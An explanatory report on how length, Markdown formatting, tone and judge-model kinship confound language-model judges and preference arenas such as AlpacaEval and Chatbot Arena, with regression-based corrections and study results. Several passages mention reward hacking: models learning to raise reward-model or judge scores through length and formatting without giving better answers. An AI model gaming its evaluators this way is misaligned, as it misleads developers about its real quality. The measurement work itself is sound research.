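# Confounds in measuring open-ended quality with language-model judges and preference arenas

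## What do judges and arenas measure, and how can a measured gain mislead?

Developers test large language models on tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. They also test them on open-ended tasks, such as writing a short story or giving advice about a difficult landlord, which have many acceptable responses and no reference answer. To grade open-ended work in bulk, developers use language-model judges, which are language models prompted to score a response or choose the better of two. They also use preference arenas, which are public sites where people compare two anonymous responses to their own prompt and vote.

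Judges and arenas supply most of the evidence for the common claim that training a model on mathematics and code also improves its writing and advice. Such improvement on tasks outside the training is called transfer. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from ByteDance's Seed laboratory, claims that its model's reasoning ability comes mainly from problems with definite answers and can generalise to problems without them. It also reports that the model has an 8% advantage in win rate over DeepSeek-R1, a rival model, on "non-reasoning tasks". A few pages later, the figure appears as an 8.0% rise in positive feedback from human evaluators, which is a slightly different measure. But the training mix also included creative writing, translation and role-play, with responses scored by a separate model. Even a real gain in writing would therefore not show that the mathematics produced it,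 and the win rate alone does not establish that the gain is real.

### Two sources of reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer. For mathematics, *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if the answer extracted from the response matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the model's program against test cases. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early version of its reasoning model this way and, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, added a second reward of equal weight for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The second reward affects how the output looks, but neither reward depends on whether the explanation reads well or would help anyone.

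Where no checker exists, developers use a reward model, which is trained on preference data to score whole responses to a prompt. Training then pushes the language model towards higher-scoring responses. The preference data can come from people or from another language model. For the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers had an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair of responses four times, averaged the verdicts and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear margin. They also kept the lengths of winning and losing responses comparable across the dataset, so that the reward would not be biased by length. They used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because they found that longer training against such a reward can lead to reward hacking, where the model learns to raise its score without giving better responses.

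A reward model in effect acts as a judge during training. If it shares a weakness with the judge that later grades the finished model, the model will learn to exploit that weakness, and the judge will score the result as an improvement.

### Scores, comparisons and votes

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one response, from pairwise comparison, in which it picks between two responses to the same prompt or declares a tie. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the judge changes. Pairwise verdicts are steadier, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The case for using judges rests largely on the same paper, in which GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human preferences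 more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. This is good evidence that judges can stand in for human voters, but weaker evidence that either group tracks quality, since a shared taste would also raise their agreement.

A win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used benchmark, computes a win rate from a judge's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts, 805 by default (*SP^2DPO*, 2026).

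Arenas use votes from the public instead of a language-model judge. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any prompt, reads two responses side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked voters to compare responses rather than score them because it is difficult to get so many different people to apply one grading rubric.

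Later evidence supports that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. Absolute approval therefore drifts down as people get used to better systems, and a developer who compared this year's approval ratings with last year's could miss a real improvement. Comparative votes largely avoid this problem, as the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

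### From verdicts to a strength score

To turn a pile of votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic model that gives each competitor a single strength score θ:

P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB)

σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two equally strong models each win half the time, because σ(0) = 0.5. A lead of 1 gives a win probability of about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The natural logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P), equals the difference in strength. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, which is an ordinary logistic regression. As Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Arena multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them resemble chess ratings.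 The scores on public leaderboards therefore look larger, but the predicted win probabilities stay the same.

Strength in this model is a tendency to win comparisons, whatever the cause. For a claim about better writing the cause matters, so it helps to split the difference in strength between a new model and an old one into three parts:

log-odds of a win = quality difference + γ × style difference + δ × kinship difference

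The quality difference is how much better the new model's responses serve the person who asked, expressed on the log-odds scale. The style difference covers features such as length, headings, bullet points and visible signs of reasoning, and γ (gamma) is the weight a judge or voter gives them when quality is equal. The kinship difference records whether the judge is more closely related to one writer than to the other, through shared weights, model family, developer or training data, and δ (delta) is the weight of that relation. Human voters have no such relation, so in an arena the kinship term drops out and the style term remains. Style and kinship are confounds because they differ between the compared responses and affect the verdict independently of quality.

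Statisticians already fit equations of this kind. In *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) set out regressions with terms for the model under test, the grader and response length, plus an interaction between grader and model to capture graders' favouritism towards particular models. There is also some evidence for using separate terms for style and for whether the judge and model are related. When *Play Favorites* (2025) added a control for length to a regression of judges' scores, its estimates of how much judges favour themselves and their model families barely changed.

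Nobody observes the quality term directly. A win rate measures only the sum of the three terms, and a regression needs a proxy for quality, usually human scores, which have their own style term.

### An inflated gain and a hidden one

Suppose a developer trains a model with RLVR on mathematics and compares it with its predecessor on writing tasks, using a judge unrelated to either. The new model writes no better than the old one, but it now tends to give long, heavily structured responses, and for this judge the style term is 0.6. The new model's chance of winning is therefore σ(0.6), or about 65%, which the developer wrongly reports as an improvement in writing.

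Suppose the training did improve the writing, by 0.6, but also made the model terse, and the judge marks terseness down by the same amount. The two effects cancel, and the new model wins 50% of comparisons. The developer concludes that training on mathematics does nothing for prose, which is also wrong. A model that writes worse by 0.3 can even win 65% of comparisons, if its style adds 0.5 and its kinship with the judge adds 0.4.

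The numbers in these cases are invented, but changing only the judge can shift a real model's score by more. Yin and colleagues trained a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family with RLVR on mathematics and had two judges grade it on the same benchmarks. It scored 29.9% with one judge and 8.9% with the other on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 64.2% and 32.8% on Arena-Hard, where the opponent was a 2023 version of GPT-4. If the Arena-Hard scores are treated as plain win rates, their log-odds are about +0.58 and −0.72. A judge that was only less discerning would pull a score towards 50% but not past it, so the two judges either apply different standards of quality or respond differently to something other than quality.

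One possible explanation for the difference is that judges favor models from their own family. The generous judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, comes from the same family as the model it was grading, while the strict one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, does not. This is only suggestive, because the judges differ in many other ways. Both judges ranked a model trained on chat prompts with a reward model above the two RLVR models that Yin and colleagues re-judged. We would expect this agreement under family bias, because all three models came from the same Qwen base, and a bonus that all of them receive cancels when they are compared with each other. A comparison between models from the same base can therefore be sound even when the win rate against an outside opponent is not.

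### What more votes can repair

Every win rate contains some random error, because another sample of prompts or voters would have given a slightly different figure, but more data reduces this error. With 805 comparisons, the inflated 65% in the first example has a 95% margin of about 3.3 points either way, and with a hundred times as many, the margin falls to a third of a point. The estimate is still centred on 65%, even though two equally good writers should each win 50% of the comparisons. That 15-point difference is bias, and more comparisons under the same conditions only measure it more precisely.

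According to Arena's *FAQ*, the leaderboard becomes more reliable as visitors cast more votes. More votes reduce random error, but they don't remove a bias in what voters prefer, and the error bars beside the ratings don't reflect such a bias either. In an example ranking that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with a rating of 1,124 and a 95% interval from 1,118 to 1,131, above the runner-up's interval, which ends at 1,114. A reader can be fairly confident that these voters preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, but the interval would be no wider if they preferred them partly for their formatting.

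Some biases are easy to correct, and the standard example is bias from the order in which answers are presented. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that newer judges still gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of pairs, depending on the model. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes as widely adopted in generating preference data. Randomizing the order also works across a large set of prompts.

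Randomising the order of answers evens out the advantage of position because each model takes the first slot about half the time. It does not remove the effects of length, formatting or kinship with the judge, which stay with a model in either slot. A judge that prefers long answers will therefore favour the more long-winded model in both orders and appear consistent.

### When the confound is also a merit

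Subtracting the whole effect of style can remove real differences in quality, because stylistic features such as length can reflect useful content. For example, when someone asks whether to accept a job abroad, one response may be two paragraphs longer than another. The extra paragraphs may raise the visa and the pension, which the person had forgotten, or they may restate the question and repeat earlier points. A word count can't distinguish between these cases. Removing every advantage associated with length would therefore discard credit for the useful advice, while making no adjustment would give credit for padding.

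In the equation, γ should measure only the effect of length on preferences between responses of equal quality. Because the data don't include quality, a fitted γ will also include some of the value of what the longer responses contain. Leaderboards that add style features to the Bradley-Terry regression have the same problem. Experiments don't easily solve it either. Zheng and colleagues note that it is hard to rephrase a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

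One could also argue that arena results need no correction for formatting, because if the target is human satisfaction, formatting that pleases voters is part of what the model does well. In slides presenting Chatbot Arena at a machine-learning conference, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". This is a fair defence of the leaderboard as a record of what people like, but not of a developer who cites it as proof of better writing or sounder advice, because a response can please at the moment of voting and still be poor advice. A feature's value also depends on the task, since headings and bullet points help a reader choose between laptops but would spoil a letter of condolence.

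## How far do length and formatting sway a language-model judge?

Lengthening the worse of two answers often makes a language-model judge prefer it. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, took pairs of answers with a known better one and had a larger model rewrite the worse answer at about twice its length. This raised the error rates of two small judges from 24.9% to 58.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 34.7% to 65.7% for Mistral-7B, both worse than chance. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers back to roughly the original length, the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%, which suggests that the added text, rather than the rewording, caused the increase.

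Stronger judges are less swayed by length and formatting, though unevenly. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and used a model to shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one. In a separate test, they made the better answer's formatting plainer and the worse one's more attractive. The length changes overturned 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 30.5% of those from OpenAI's o4-mini and 73.8% of those from Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned specifically to judge. The formatting changes, however, overturned more of Claude's correct verdicts (22.1%) than o4-mini's (13.7%).

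The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Zhou and colleagues kept only the rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself clearly favors long and formatted answers, so this filter probably lowered the figures by removing some of the pairs most likely to trigger the bias. But some verdicts flip whenever a judge sees a reworded pair, which would raise the figures.

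Both experiments fix in advance which answer is better. In an ordinary evaluation nobody knows which answer is better, so any correction for length has to be inferred from patterns in the verdicts.

### Predicting the verdict at equal length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length, which researchers still use. In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares each of a model's answers with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The length-controlled win rate estimates what the average probability would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

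To get there, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic model with three terms:

P(model m beats baseline b on prompt x) = σ( (θm − θb) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψm − ψb) · dx )

The first term is a difference in strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the second, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function levels off at −1 and +1, so an extra paragraph changes this term a lot when the two answers are about equally long, but only a little when one is already far longer. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts vary with length for this model. In the third term, dx is the prompt's difficulty for the baseline, and the ψ values allow the effect of that difficulty to differ between models.

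The fitting happens in two stages. Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of every prompt from all the models on the leaderboard together. They then hold those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so a new entry does not change the scores of older ones. Finally they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the prompts:

Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( (θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) · dx )

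Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is as strong as the baseline on every prompt, that its answers are always one standard deviation longer, and that φ is 0.8. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the raw win rate is 65%. Doubling the excess length would raise the raw win rate only to 68%. The length-controlled win rate is 50% in both cases.

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping model and baseline turns a score of 60% into 40%. Dividing the win rate by a function of length would generally lose these properties.

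The length-controlled score depends on the length coefficient φ, which the regression estimates by comparing prompts where the model's answers were relatively long with prompts where they were relatively short. If the model writes longer answers where it has more useful content to provide, φ includes some of the value of that content. If its answers are longer than the baseline's on nearly every prompt, hardly any pairs are close to equal length, so the equal-length score is an extrapolation.

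Dubois and colleagues exploited the same weakness by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that full-length answers would have won, which raised the score from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. The published metric includes a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Few developers would do this on purpose, but a model whose answers are short because they lack content creates a milder version of the same pattern.

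### One model, asked to be terse or wordy

To measure how much length affected the raw score, Dubois and colleagues gave several models the same prompts under three conditions: no instruction about length, a request to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, and a request for as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, for four of the models.

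| Model | Terse: raw | Terse: controlled | Normal: raw | Normal: controlled | Wordy: raw | Wordy: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varied by 41 points depending on one sentence in the prompt. Asking for detail also moved Claude 2.1 from just below to well above the June 2023 GPT-4 with its normal prompt. Controlling for length reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range to about 10 points and almost eliminated Mixtral's.

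For Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, however, the controlled scores still differed by about 12 points between terse and wordy answers, compared with 15 and 14 points before the correction. The regression may have removed too little of the length effect for these two models. But the experiment held the model constant, not the quality of its answers, so the wordy answers may also have been better. A model that tries to be brief can leave out something the reader needs.

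The correction also reordered the March 2024 leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral-based model tuned on a reward model's preferences, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight. Dubois and colleagues found the largest falls among open models trained on preference data, which fits the hypothesis that those models had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers.

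Dubois and colleagues argue that the corrected scores are better, citing a rise in rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). Agreement with Arena is also a limited standard, because Arena's voters respond to style too.

### When longer answers contain more

The main objection to subtracting the effect of length is that part of that effect comes from content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability is independent of length and covers trustworthiness, meaning whether an answer is correct, consistent and free of toxic material. Information mass is the amount of information an answer carries, which depends on length. In the paper's controlled experiments, length affected the verdicts through information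 mass.

Human comparisons in the preprint of *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) suggest that the length-controlled win rate discards credit for content. The researchers compared sets of GPT-4 answers with AlpacaEval's standard reference answers. People preferred the quality-enhanced set 66.7% of the time and the judge preferred it 70.2% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, which would mean the enhancement achieved nothing. People preferred a concise set only 10.8% of the time and the judge preferred it 16.0% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate was too high, at 35.2%.

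People may also like length for bad reasons, so their agreement with the raw score doesn't prove that it measures quality. Hu and colleagues' method, AdapAlpaca, provides a stronger test by comparing answers of similar length. It keeps the model's answer and replaces the reference answer with one from the same length band. Against these references, the quality-enhanced answers won 58.9% of human comparisons and 57.8% of the judge's. That is eight or nine points above 50%, where the regression had predicted no advantage. The concise answers won 29.6% and 28.4%, less than the regression had predicted.

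The two methods measure slightly different things. The regression predicts how the model's answers would fare at the baseline's length, whereas AdapAlpaca replaces the baseline's answers with ones close in length to the model's, and these may be better or worse for reasons other than length. Even so, actual comparisons between answers of similar length are better evidence than predictions about hypothetical answers.

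However, greater information mass does not always make an answer better. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, which uses a simple question, GPT-4 preferred a deliberately redundant answer to a shorter one. The researchers attribute this to the redundant answer's greater information mass, but a reader would learn nothing more from it. Information mass therefore includes both useful detail and repetition, so it remains unknown how much of the length effect judges are right to reward.

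### Padding, cutting and the choice of judge

One way to separate useful detail from repetition is to build pairs of answers that differ in only one of the two. Soumik (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges* with five judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B. For 50 questions, he had a model expand a short answer without adding new facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. For another 25 pairs, he paired a full answer of about 485 words with a copy cut mechanically to about 40% of its length. A judge that responds only to length will prefer the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds only to content will prefer it in the second set but call a tie or choose the shorter answer in the first.

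All five judges preferred complete answers to ones with content cut, choosing the complete answer in 88% to 100% of those pairs. Their verdicts on padding differed. Soumik measures padding bias as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no net preference. Llama scored +0.44, Gemini Pro +0.40 and Gemini Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12.

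In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly padded answer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the unpadded one. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, which correctly measures a preference for length but weakens the claim that the preference is for filler. Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may also be noise at this sample size. The paper's corrected scores contradict one of its summary claims, that every judge prefers conciseness. The large gap between Llama and Claude is more reliable than either judge's exact score.

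*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of different material, also found that judges disagree about length. It analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions from SciArena, an arena where researchers vote. Four open models judged each pair in both orders. The regression estimates the effect of length while holding several other features equal, including the number and variety of citations and the amount of content that only one of the two answers contains. It also allows for differences between models, subjects and question types.

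An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length advantage over its rival raised its chance of winning by 10.1 points with Llama 3.3-70B as the judge, 11.1 with Gemma 3-27B and about 9 with Qwen3-30B. Length had no effect with Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to compare answers. For the researchers who voted, the estimated effect was −1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

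Hou and colleagues control for unique content, which helps test whether judges favor longer answers only because they contain more information. Three of the judges still rewarded length after this adjustment. However, the measure of content is crude because it depends on how closely the wording of one answer matches the other in meaning, so it can count an irrelevant digression as content. The analysis is also entirely correlational.

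Length bias differs between judges, so an evaluator who changes the judge has to fit the length correction again. A deduction that suits Gemma would penalise long answers judged by Skywork for an advantage they did not receive. AlpacaEval's φ also needs refitting for a new judge, because Dubois and colleagues estimated it from the verdicts of one judge with one prompt.

How much people favour longer answers also varies between datasets. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second set of scientific questions, ResearchQA, with 169 usable comparisons by annotators who had doctorates or were working towards them. This time, a standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of being preferred by people by 21.4 points. It raised the chance by 9.1 points with Llama, 11.2 with Gemma and 5.9 with Qwen, and again had no significant effect with Skywork. These three judges therefore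 favoured length more than people did on SciArena but less than people did on ResearchQA. Removing their length effect would bring them closer to the SciArena voters but take them further from the ResearchQA annotators.

However, the ResearchQA figure is less reliable than it looks, because every comparison involves the same two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If one of them usually wrote longer answers and people preferred it for another reason, the regression could attribute that preference to length.

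### Headings, bullets and the kind of task

Most chat models format their answers with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. To isolate its effect, Soumik wrote the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and showed each of the 50 pairs in both orders. On the scale he used for length, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini Pro, +0.72 for Gemini Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown had a far stronger effect than padding on Claude, and about the same effect as padding on Llama.

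Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. Soumik and a volunteer therefore chose between the Markdown and plain-prose versions in 30 pairs, and they picked Markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Llama's figure looks moderate only because many of its verdicts were ties. It picked plain prose just 3% of the time, so Markdown won about 96% of its decisive verdicts. Excluding ties, GPT-4o picked Markdown 57% of the time, the same as the two people.

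The study had just two annotators, one of whom knew what it was about, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. It therefore can't show how much formatting readers in general want. But a near-unanimous preference among judges is hard to reconcile with how little the two readers agreed, and Gemini Pro's 97% is well outside the 13-point margin that Soumik gives for the human figure.

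The preference for Markdown also varies with the task, and for one judge it reverses. On factual questions, scores ranged from +0.40 for GPT-4o to +1.00 for Claude, which chose Markdown every time. On creative writing, GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45), Claude had no net preference, and Gemini Pro (+0.25) and Gemini Flash (+0.40) preferred Markdown. Each figure comes from only ten questions shown in two orders. On technical subjects, the judges may be rewarding answers that really are easier to read.

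Soumik gives no such breakdown for length. It is therefore unclear whether a judge that gives higher scores to longer explanations also gives them to longer poems, and a length correction fitted on general prompts could be too large or too small for fiction.

### Attempts to make judges less biased

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction to their prompt, 97% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. The 1% to 3% that changed are too few to remove a length effect of around ten points per standard deviation.

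More elaborate prompts improve agreement with people, at least for some judges. Soumik tested nine strategies on 400 comparisons from the MT-Bench benchmark. The best was a combined strategy in which the judge reasons step by step, scores both answers on five criteria, repeats this with the answers in reverse order, and declares a tie if the two verdicts conflict. Agreement with human verdicts rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, but barely changed for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points. Claude's and Flash's gains from the combined strategy remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's does not, and the paper is inconsistent about whether Claude's gain from reasoning alone does.

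Agreement with people did not guarantee freedom from bias. Under the combined strategy, the preference for longer answers in the padding test rose for four of the five judges, including GPT-4o (from −0.04 to +0.28) and Claude (from −0.12 to +0.14). Only Gemini Pro's fell, from +0.40 to +0.32. One possible reason for these increases is that completeness is among the five criteria, and padding can look like completeness. Another is that the people whose verdicts served as the standard liked longer answers themselves. The combined strategy also did little to reduce the preference for Markdown, which was +0.73 for Claude and +0.74 for Gemini Pro. Step-by-step reasoning alone worked better, reducing it from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini Pro.

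The benefit of each strategy also depends on the material. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. Judging each pair in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because conflicting verdicts counted as ties on questions that had a right answer.

Zhou and colleagues went further by training a small Qwen judge on pairs in which the worse answer had a misleading feature, such as extra length or confident phrasing. Across all twelve kinds of bias in their benchmark, the share of correct verdicts that such features could overturn fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these pairs reduced it only to 20.7%. Yet the retrained judge was right more often on the manipulated pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). Because most of the manipulations put the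 attractive feature on the worse answer, the judge may have done better on them by learning a bias against long and polished answers.

A simpler option for formatting, which Soumik recommends, is to convert both answers to the same format before the judge sees them. This works reasonably well where layout adds little, because the conversion keeps the words. There is no equivalent for length, because shortening one answer to match another requires deciding which parts of it matter.

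### When training changes how much a model writes

Suppose RLVR on mathematics leaves a model writing longer advice than its predecessor. With a judge like Llama 3.3-70B or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the raw win rate will probably overstate any improvement. If the length-controlled rate stays well above 50%, length alone is unlikely to explain the wins. If it drops to about 50%, the developer still can't conclude that the extra text was padding, because Hu and colleagues' quality-enhanced answers showed the same drop but still beat opponents of similar length. It is more informative to compare the model with its predecessor when both write at the greater length, which the predecessor will usually do if prompted for more detail.

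Most of these judges underrate a model that training has made terser. GPT-4 Turbo lost 27 points of raw win rate just by being concise, so a fall from 50% to 40% after training is weak evidence that a model writes worse. Controlling for length restores some of the loss, but it can restore too much, as it did for the concise answers that people chose only 10.8% of the time. A terse reply about a dispute with a landlord may have dropped a repeated reassurance or the deadline for filing a complaint. The regression treats both omissions as missing length, so someone has to read the answers to see what the shorter ones leave out.

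Another check is to run the same comparison with judges that have different preferences. A gain that appears with Gemma and disappears with Skywork may well come from length, although Skywork also penalizes other features, such as citations. On SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning with Skywork by 12.8 points. The check matters most when training changes length and layout together. A model that starts to put everything under headings could gain with Claude on factual questions and lose with GPT-4o on short stories, without getting better or worse at either.

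## What does a style-controlled leaderboard correct, and what does it leave?

Arena's voters also respond to length and formatting, so a model can climb the leaderboard without giving better answers. In August 2024 the site introduced a second ranking that adjusts for this. In the post *Does style matter?*, LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, said it suspected that style explained why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. Its method, style control, estimates each model's strength while holding four features equal: answer length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists.

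### Adding style to the regression

Style control adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ( (θA − θB) + γ1·Z1 + γ2·Z2 + γ3·Z3 + γ4·Z4 )

Each Z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature in the votes. A logistic regression estimates the models' strengths and the feature weights together. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths, which amounts to predicting which model would win if the two answers matched on all four features.

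For each feature, LMSYS calculates the difference as a proportion of the total:

Z = normalize( (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count) )

Before normalization, an answer twice as long as its rival always scores 0.33 on length, whether the answers are 40 and 20 tokens or 2,000 and 1,000. An answer of 520 tokens scores only 0.02 against one of 500, although the difference is 20 tokens, the same as between 40 and 20. The length-controlled AlpacaEval metric, by contrast, starts from the absolute difference in length. The post doesn't define "normalize", but the word usually means rescaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1. That reading fits LMSYS's comparison of the coefficients, which makes little sense unless the features share a scale.

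As in AlpacaEval's correction, the length coefficient comes from comparing prompts on which a model writes more with prompts on which it writes less. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model beats a rival 60% of the time and always writes answers one standard deviation longer. Its log-odds of winning are 0.405. LMSYS found a length coefficient of 0.249, so length would account for 0.249 of this and strength for the remaining 0.156. The model would then win about 54% of comparisons at equal length.

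The other coefficients were much smaller, at 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor. But when it left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the lists coefficient then included some of length's effect. This makes the combined correction more trustworthy than the separate estimates for the four features.

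### Which models rose and fell

Five models in LMSYS's overall table shared sixth place before the correction. With all four features controlled, they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. The table gives their ranks and that of Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
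| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The three models that fell were the smaller, faster versions in their families. On hard prompts, Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to thirteenth and GPT-4o-mini from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

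Claude 3 Opus gained eight places from the Markdown correction and only two from the length correction, even though length has the largest coefficient. The size of a model's shift depends on the coefficient multiplied by the difference between its style and that of other models, so a model that uses little formatting can gain a lot from a small coefficient. Ranks are also a coarse measure, because a small change in score can move a model several places when scores are close.

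These shifts match the suspicions that prompted the analysis, which makes them plausible but doesn't independently confirm that the new ranking is more accurate.

### Emoji and tone

By 2025 the models on the site had become noticeably more expressive. That April, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and assign the chatbot's side one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. They also ran the regression with emoji and tone but without length and formatting.

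| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Markdown headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Markdown lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Markdown bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

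Length still has by far the largest coefficient, at 0.2381. If the feature is measured in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins an otherwise even match about 56% of the time, which is σ(0.2381). This is worth about 41 points on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Multiplying the coefficient by 400, as Angelopoulos and colleagues describe for model strengths, would give 95 points instead. The percentage is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on how the leaderboard scales its ratings.

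Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone. Positive tones helped, while neutral or negative ones hurt. The tone coefficients were larger when the regression left out length and formatting, which suggests that positive answers also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted.

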